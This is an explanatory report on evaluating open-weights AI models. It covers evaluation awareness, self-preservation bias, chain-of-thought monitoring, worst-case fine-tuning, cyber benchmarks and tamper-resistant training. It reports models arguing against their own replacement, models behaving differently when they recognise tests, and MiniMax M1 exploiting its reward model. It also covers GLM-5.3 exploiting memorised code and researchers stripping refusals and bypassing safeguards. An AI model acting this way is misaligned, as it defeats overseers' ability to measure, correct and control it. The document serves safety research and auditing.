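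The team then tested whether existing methods could predict from the activations which answers would contain the sign. It tried ten linear probes; the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words; and "activation oracles", which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUROC for the best version of each method was 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for the oracles. Hua's direction, the most effective one for steering without loss of performance, had a median of 0.49, which is no better than guessing, so a direction that changes a behaviour can be useless for detecting it.

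This task was harder than the one Heidari and colleagues set their probe, which had to separate a benchmark from ordinary conversations. These methods had to find the prompts within a single set that the model would treat as a test. An auditor needs a detector that can do this to decide which results to discard.

The marked model is an imperfect standard because it responds mainly to the format of exam questions and much less to signs that someone is probing its safety. When it was told nothing about testing, it marked only 5% of its answers to HarmBench, even though all HarmBench prompts are safety tests.

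### Does recognition change the result?

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for which evaluation awareness was a practical concern. The researchers gave 23 models the benchmark scores of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement, and asked whether to switch. The replacement had the better average score. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model argued against switching in the first role and for switching in the second.

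A model that judged only by the scores would have a rate of zero, and one that answered at random would have a rate of 25%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 49.4%. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A high rate could reflect either a wish to continue or a habit of arguing for whatever role the prompt assigns, and the team doesn't claim to have identified a motive.

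Some models wrote in their reasoning that the question might be a test. If this made them more careful, the true rates would be higher than those measured, so the team steered two open-weights models away from evaluation awareness. In Nemotron, the self-preservation rate hardly changed, from 56.7% to 56.2%. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking it fell from 33.2% to 22.4%, although that model's results varied a lot between ordinary runs. Neither result suggests that awareness had been hiding a stronger bias.

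But there was very little awareness to suppress. Phrases about being tested appeared in only 0.8% of Nemotron's outputs before steering and 0.7% afterwards. Steering towards awareness instead raised that share to 5.2% and lowered the self-preservation rate to 39.9%. So recognising a test probably can lower the measured bias, even if it seldom did so in the original experiment.

Other studies disagree about the size of such effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weights reasoning models. In another, steering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to run the causal test on each model.

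### Watching the activations during reasoning

An auditor may also want to know where in its reasoning a model recognises harm or decides to comply. Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, collected more than 50,000 sentences of reasoning from three distilled versions of R1 and from Qwen3-8B in response to harmful prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each sentence with up to three of 20 behaviours, such as stating a legal concern, guessing the user's motive or planning to refuse.

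The team computed a direction for each behaviour, again by a difference of means, and compared it with the activations of the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama at each token the model wrote. The middle layers separated the behaviours best. Directions built from all four models' sentences worked better than directions built from the target model's sentences alone, which suggests that similar models represent these behaviours in similar ways.

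The team presents this as a proof of concept. They show detection on one harmful prompt and one harmless one, and don't report how often a monitor would raise a false alarm. The signal for "flag prompt as harmful" was active early on even for the harmless prompt, which asked for gift ideas for a ten-year-old who likes science.

A more basic gap is that the labels come from the text, so the directions represent behaviour that the models wrote down. Chacón Menke and colleagues assume that the same behaviour looks similar inside the model when it isn't written down, but they leave testing this to future work. The methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried give some reason to doubt the assumption. But Chan and colleagues found that activations predicted unsafe answers better than the written reasoning did, so monitoring activations can be useful even if it misses a lot.

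The labels for suspecting a test were also unevenly spread across the models. Of the 402 labels, 364 came from the two models based on Qwen3-8B and only 38 from the other two. An audit that counted written remarks about being tested would rate the second pair as less aware, although the models might differ only in what they write.

### How developers train the chain of thought

How the developer trained the chain of thought partly determines whether an auditor can trust it. Most developers of open-weights models reward correct answers and also shape the reasoning itself.

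DeepSeek filtered R1's training examples for readability, removing reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Later in training, the harmlessness reward model scored both the reasoning and the answer, while the helpfulness reward model scored only the answer. This rewarded R1 for reasoning that looked harmless. Such training might make the reasoning safer, or it might teach the model to leave the harmful parts out of its written reasoning.

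MiniMax, another Chinese developer, trained its M1 model's reasoning heavily against a reward model. M1 learned to exploit the reward model's bias towards long text, so MiniMax had to keep recalibrating the reward model. For Qwen3, Alibaba removed examples that contained guesswork or reasoning that contradicted the answer, but did not say whether its later preference training scored the reasoning. Moonshot penalised length so strongly when training Kimi K2, a predecessor of K3, that the model's reasoning rarely exceeds a paragraph.

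Even without intending to hide anything, a developer who filters training examples for correct answers and tidy reasoning may keep some in which the model cheated without mentioning it. The next model then learns to do the same. It isn't known how much this has affected any released model.

Donnelly's model shows that training can make a model mention tests less often without removing the behaviour. After training, Qwen3.5-27B described MMLU items as test questions in 17% of its responses, down from 34.5%, but it still put the sign on 99.7% of its answers.

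### Checks on closed models

Evaluation awareness is well established in closed models. Donnelly and colleagues report results from Anthropic's system card, for which the UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of interactions, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. This matches the gap between recognition and mention in the open models, although a model that answers correctly when asked may not have considered during the interaction whether it was being tested.

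Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on the alignment of a closed Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Researchers have checked the causal findings much less. Hua, Heidari and Migliarini all steered open-weights models of at most 49 billion parameters, and AuditBench used only Llama and Qwen models. Migliarini's team could measure closed models' self-preservation rates through their APIs, but couldn't repeat the steering on them. The team also found steering infeasible on R1, although its weights are public.

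The team therefore couldn't interpret one of its results. In that experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a self-preservation rate of only 12.7%, but phrases about being tested appeared in 9.4% of its outputs, far more than in Nemotron's. Haiku may be less biased, or it may have answered more carefully because it recognised the test. Anthropic has the weights and could run the steering experiment itself, or let outside auditors do so under the secure arrangements that Casper and colleagues proposed.

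## Worst-case tests before and after release

Anyone can modify an open-weights model before using it, so a worst-case test is meant to estimate what a determined adversary could get the model to do after modifying it.

### What a test of the released model misses

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights. The paper notes that other developers had estimated the possible harms of recent open-weights models from how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates apply only to the released version of each model.

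Refusals can hide what a model knows. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's tests, a set of long-form questions about biological threats, because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and added training in biology, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Further training can also give a model skills it lacked at release, and an attacker can connect it to a web browser or other tools. A test of the released model misses these gains even if the model never refuses anything.

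*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what the main developers of open-weights models had disclosed. Meta generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities in its Llama models. Alibaba published a short safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5, apparently without first trying to remove the safeguards. DeepSeek had not yet published any safety evaluation of R1.

### Marginal risk

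A model can be dangerous and still add little danger to the world, if people can already do the same harm by other means. Marginal risk is the difference that the release makes:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with the release}} - R_{\text{without it}}$$

The second term covers search engines, textbooks, open models that people have already downloaded, and closed models that an attacker can trick into helping. Nobody can measure either term directly, so researchers compare test scores. Suppose a modified new model scores 54% on a test of dangerous knowledge and the best existing open model scores 50%. By this measure, the release adds 4 percentage points, even if 54% is alarming on its own.

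Wallace and colleagues gave this difference more weight than OpenAI had in its earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weights model after release.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The team imagined an attacker who couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, a good reinforcement learning system and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. It then played the attacker, using OpenAI's internal training methods, and called this malicious fine-tuning.

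OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracked biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The team tested the first two but not self-improvement, because the model was far from the framework's "High" level there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

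To remove the refusals, the team continued the model's reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. The team also trained the model on biological tasks with a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

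The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below "High" in both fields. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The modified gpt-oss beat this version by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three.

The team also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but on three of the tests at least one of the others came close. The fourth test asks about errors in laboratory procedures that biologists had used themselves and that can't be found online. On this test, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other models even before the extra training. It remained weak at finding errors in procedures compared with human experts.

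SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser. This result is less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests, though the lead over R1-0528 is still small.

The extra training hardly helped with cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints.

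The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in working as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of some software at home could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

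Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, but would not significantly advance the frontier. They write that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### Objections to the gpt-oss study

OpenAI judged its own release. It chose the benchmarks, trained the attacker's version, wrote the definition of "High" and had an interest in the result. In its defence, few outsiders could have run the test, which required access to the model before release, a large budget and a training system as good as OpenAI's. The company also brought in SecureBio and received comments from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anyone with enough hardware can now repeat the experiment on the public weights, but a bad result would come too late to stop the release. Outside testers need access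 before release if their findings are to affect the decision.

The study also depends on a baseline that rises as more capable open models are released. Suppose open models score 40 on some scale of danger and become seriously dangerous at 60. Five releases that each add 4 points would reach that level, even though each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. They did so by comparing gpt-oss with o3 and the "High" level as well as with other open models.

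That answers the objection only if developers stop when they reach the absolute limit, regardless of what their competitors have already published. At that point the two measures conflict, because holding back a model may protect very few people if an equally dangerous one is already available.

The baseline was also unfair because the team gave the three competing models no malicious fine-tuning. With the same training, they would probably have scored higher, narrowing gpt-oss's lead. This error makes the marginal risk look too large, so correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion.

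Benchmark scores also do not measure how easy a model is to use. With about 120 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b is less than a fifth the size of R1, so many more people can run and retrain it. Two models with the same score can therefore add different amounts of risk. Wallace and colleagues note that they did not measure ease of fine-tuning.

The most serious limitation seems to be that the result will age. The team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and it warns that it may have fallen short of the model's maximum ability. Attackers can apply better methods to the same weights for years. (OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from the training data, and an attacker might try to teach it again.)

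### How the safety gap grows with model size

Dombrowski and her co-authors at FAR.AI wanted a test that any developer could run. Their program tests a model, removes its safeguards by fine-tuning it or editing its weights, and then tests it again. They call the difference between the two results the safety gap.

Ideally, the test would consist of realistic dangerous requests with answers written by experts. No such benchmark exists as far as the team knows, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. The team therefore multiplied two simpler measurements:

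$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

Accuracy is measured on nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The program takes whichever answer letter the model gives the highest probability, so a tendency to refuse doesn't lower the score. The compliance rate is the share of 1,111 open-ended harmful questions that the model tries to answer.

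For example, a large model that gets 70% of the knowledge questions right and complies with 10% of harmful requests has an effective capability of 7%. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95% and leaves its accuracy unchanged, the figure rises to 66.5%, a gap of 59.5 points. A small model with 40% accuracy and the same compliance rates goes from 4% to 38%, a gap of 34 points, so refusals masked more capability in the larger model.

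Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as model size increased. If the trend continues, a refusal rate measured on the released version will become a worse guide to the danger as models grow.

The percentages are crude. With four choices per question, a model that knows nothing but complies with every request has an effective capability of 25%, just from guessing. The multiplication also assumes that a model knows as much about the requests it refuses as about those it answers. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work.

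The method measures only abilities that a model has but refuses to use. OpenAI also tried to make its model more capable, which the toolkit doesn't do. None of the models in these experiments writes out long reasoning, and Kimi K3 is nearly seven times the size of the largest one tested. The program can alter a model only on a single server, which limits its use on models as large as Kimi K3.

### GLM-5.2 and the lag on cyber tasks

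Government institutes have concentrated on cybersecurity, where they can run a model in a simulated network and see how far it gets. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

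The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks. One of these, The Last Ones, takes place on a corporate network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps from first access to final goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and typically stalled at step 11. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

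Open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who can accept many failures could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and also placed the model's cyber capabilities near those of Opus 4.6. Epoch's later figure of six to seven months for cyber capabilities is at the upper end of the British range.

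Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but agreed after a few attempts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick with cleverly worded prompts than other Chinese open models, but this matters little once someone runs it on their own hardware.

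SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

### Kimi K3

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 together after Moonshot began offering it as a service on 16 July 2026 and before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

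The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a flaw and gets credit for each stage of turning it into an exploit. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The institutes also ran K3 ten times on The Last Ones.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
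|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Average steps reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

On ExploitBench, K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, while the US models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average, according to The Decoder. But K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly available closed models had already done this, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

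UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They tested it on a simulated network that had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that was built in deliberately. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The gap between 32.2% and 76.2% is therefore a difference in ability, and probably overstates how much more help an ordinary attacker could get from a US model. Safeguards can also block legitimate users. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after US models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

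The comparison has two other weak points. K3's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The US models are also unnamed (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so readers can't convert the difference in scores into a lag in months.

### GLM-5.3

AISI had warned that it couldn't use its July estimate to predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, suggests that they can. Z.ai launched it in August 2026, after delaying it by two weeks for more safety testing.

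In September, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 flaws, making 410 attempts in all. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). On this benchmark, an open model had almost caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months. CAISI also put the lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

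*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic chose the techniques, and it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But it isn't alone in its view of the model's abilities, since CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber tasks so far.

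In October the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's.

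Some scores may be too high. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model had memorised much of the original code, and that this contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model could compare the altered program with the version it had memorised, which it couldn't do with unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between open and closed models.

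Over these few months, open models went from stalling at step 11 of the simulated attack to sometimes finishing it. K3 produced no complete exploits in its test, while GLM-5.3 later produced 50 in its own. K3 scored 8 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which a developer could have described as a modest marginal risk.

### Which tests changed the model

| Test | Model | Timing | Did the testers alter the model? |
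|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Before release | Yes: they removed refusals and trained it in biology and hacking |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 | After release | Yes: they removed refusals |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | After release | No |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Before the weights were public | No |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | After release | Only in one experiment, which weakened refusals |
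| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | After release | No |

Testing an unaltered model gives a minimum estimate of what an attacker could do with its weights. If K3 completes a network attack once in ten attempts as Moonshot supplied it, a skilled attacker can do at least that well with it. An altered version could get further than the 17 steps K3 reached on average.

The gap between a model's test score and its true maximum depends partly on how often it refuses. On one biology test, gpt-oss's score rose from zero to above the expert baseline, partly because it stopped refusing. K3 and GLM-5.2 refused little or nothing in the cyber tests, so removing their refusals would have made little difference to those scores. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks.

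Better tools and further training could raise the scores too. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks its results are probably slight underestimates. OpenAI's hacking training improved gpt-oss very little, but that model failed mostly because it was a poor agent. The same training might do more for GLM-5.3, which can already carry out long attacks, or might add nothing because Z.ai has trained the model thoroughly.

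None of the tests in the table can settle this, because nobody trained K3 or GLM-5.3 in hacking the way OpenAI trained gpt-oss. Few evaluators have the hardware to retrain K3. Moonshot was in the best position to do so, because it had the hardware and had the weights before it published them.

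## Experiments on safeguards meant to survive modification

Developers sometimes publish a content filter alongside a model's weights. Users can leave the filter out, so it does not stop a determined attacker, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends such filters because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give companies a safeguard to build into their products.

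Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a little fine-tuning can remove them, and the model still has the knowledge it had declined to share. Researchers have therefore tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, and training the model so that later fine-tuning either fails to make it harmful or ruins the model. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards too much trouble for most attackers.

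### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. If the developer removes texts about a dangerous subject from the pretraining data beforehand, an attacker who removes the model's refusals is left with a model that knows little about that subject. The attacker then has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable texts and much more training.

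Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so a program has to decide which documents to remove. Two measures describe how well it does this:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful documents removed}}{\text{all harmful documents}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}$$

Suppose a collection of one million documents includes 1,000 harmful ones, and a filter removes 10,000 documents, 950 of them harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful documents (its recall), but only 9.5% of the documents it removes are harmful (its precision). The model still trains on 99% of the collection, so the low precision may be acceptable, unless the model needed the harmless documents that were removed to learn a subject such as medicine.

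O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data in several stages. This can save computing power, because a quick check can pass most documents and leave the doubtful ones for a slower check. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

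The team then attacked its own models with fine-tuning. According to the UK AI Security Institute, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting this as defences added after training, and didn't significantly reduce the models' performance. The filtered models withstood thousands of training steps, whereas outside testers have repeatedly undone refusal training and "unlearning" (training meant to make a model forget a subject) within dozens. Anthropic also found that filtering could reduce harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones.

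These favourable accounts come from people connected to the study. The institute took part in it, and O'Brien is the second author of the paper by Casper and colleagues. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the training texts might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how big. If the removed documents came from the public web, an attacker may be able to find them there too.

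An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats effectively when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Many people now connect models to search engines, which can supply such documents automatically. A model that knows nothing about a field might search it badly, as untrained people tend to, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models. O'Brien's team found that some unlearning techniques helped stop a model from using the supplied information, but those techniques didn't survive tampering.

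### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite the company's worst-case study as evidence that the filtering was ineffective. They suggest that how well filtering works depends on how the developer does it. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers' model documentation often omits how much data they removed and how much computing they used to remove it.

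Casper and colleagues read the research as showing that filtering works best when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, and works poorly for niche scientific topics. This may be because a model that has learned the rest of a field can work out a missing part, or learn it quickly from a few examples. Filtering also does little about simple tendencies, such as a readiness to write insults. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded that filtering may be better at preventing help with weapons development than at preventing offensive text.

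Web access could be another reason, since the browser that OpenAI's testers gave gpt-oss could have supplied information that the filter had removed. But web access can't explain the model's lead over other open models on questions about laboratory errors, because the answers aren't online. Finding such errors probably depends largely on ordinary biology, which a filter for hazardous material would leave in.

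### Why hacking skills are harder to filter

Few people need information about biological weapons from a model, so a developer can remove much of that material without losing many customers. Programming is different, because a programmer who asks a model whether a login page handles unexpected input correctly wants it to look for the same flaws an intruder would. Finding them takes the same understanding of the code whether the user then fixes them or exploits them.

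A developer who removed everything about software flaws would therefore probably end up with a worse coding model, and coding is one of the main things customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of the conflict between safety and commercial usefulness.

Even a thorough filter might not be enough, because language models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information. Ordinary code that any filter would pass might therefore teach a model to attack programs. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

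### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to filter out hacking skills in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Most of the work seems to have gone into reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

During development, Moonshot noticed cyber-related texts and tasks in its mid-training text and reinforcement-learning environments, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and the final adjustments, and the environments are simulated workplaces where the model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general coding exercises.

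To measure the effect of these precautions, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without them. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%, The Indian Express reports.

That drop of 9.5 points is small compared with the improvement over the previous model, K3, which scored 33 on the same test according to *Closing in on Mythos 5* (Colville, 2026). The score rose by 48 points with filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot attributes the rise to better coding data, which it says improved the model's cyber skills in general. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, concludes that filtering slows the growth of these skills but doesn't stop it while coding ability keeps improving.

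The figures support Colville's conclusion about filtering only the later stages of training, but they are weaker evidence about filtering from the start. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so removing material from the later stages couldn't remove what K3 had already learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered out material on their subject from the start.

Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran its own cybersecurity tests on K3.1 Pro and rated it above every other open-weights model. It also found that K3.1 Pro refused none of the questions on safety grounds. These results are independent evidence that the released model is capable, but measuring the effect of the filtering would also require testing the unfiltered version.

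IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) lists these scores on three cyber tests:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| Moonshot's own test | 81.0 | 57.1 | – | – |

Despite the filtering, K3.1 Pro's ExploitBench score is close to the 76.2% that UK AISI and CAISI measured for the leading US models about three months earlier. Different testers can get different scores from the same model, so the comparison is rough.

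Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. K3.1 Pro meets that standard because several closed models score higher. But the standard doesn't account for attackers who need a model that no company can monitor or switch off, and for them K3.1 Pro may well be an advance.

Neither The Indian Express nor Colville mentions any test of whether fine-tuning could restore the missing 9.5 points. Restoring them might be fairly easy, because Moonshot withheld hacking practice from a model that could already program very well, and an attacker could supply similar practice. The main obstacle would be the hardware needed to retrain such a large model. Moonshot published the weights in early November, so researchers with enough computing power can now test this.

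### Training a model to resist change

Tamper-resistant training accepts that the model may have dangerous knowledge, and tries to make fine-tuning a poor way to reach it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen methods of this kind. The most direct ones simulate an attack during training and minimise

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

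Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The first term, $L_{\text{align}}$, is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on ordinary ones. For the second term, the developer simulates a short run of harmful fine-tuning, which produces altered weights $\theta'$. The penalty $R$ is high if the attack worked, and $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts relative to the first term. Training then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack works less well.

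An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so the developer can choose $R$ to prevent either. $R$ can penalise the model for losing its refusals after the attack, which Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring, or for remaining useful, which they call self-destruction. One self-destruction method, CTRAP, trains the model to answer ordinary conversation with only a fixed error token after a simulated harmful step.

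Other methods don't simulate an attack. Some train the model to keep refusing despite small changes to its weights or activations. Some push the model's activations for harmful content towards random noise, which leaves less information for fine-tuning to use. Others tie harmful and ordinary behaviour together, so that training the model to be better at harmful tasks makes it worse at ordinary ones.

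Zloczower and colleagues argue that all these methods share a weakness. Each prepares the model for a limited attack, but the attacker sees the released weights before deciding how long to train. Even if the developer simulates a longer attack, the attacker can always train for longer.

A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose the harmful loss, which measures how badly the model imitates harmful answers, falls by 0.1 over the first unit of distance that the weights move from their released values, and steeply after that. Each training step moves the weights by 0.1 times the slope, so the first steps cover 0.01 units each. Ten simulated steps lower the loss by only 0.01, and the defence looks sound. After 100 steps, the attacker reaches the steep part. If the slope there is 2, a single step covers 0.2 units and lowers the loss by 0.4, forty times as much as the first ten steps together.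 Zloczower and colleagues caution that this is one possible mechanism and may not apply to every anchoring method.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

To test the argument, the team applied six of the fifteen defences to each of four open-weights models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It fine-tuned every defended model on harmful examples at three intensities, for a total of 72 runs, and did the same with undefended copies. It recorded results at 21 points in each run, using the StrongREJECT grader to score harmfulness from 0 to 1 and 600 general questions to measure ability.

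In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness began to climb after about as much training as in the undefended model. The defences made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 at the highest intensity, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

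The final harmfulness score doesn't show whether the attacker got a useful model. These four runs, all at the highest intensity, had quite different outcomes:

| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
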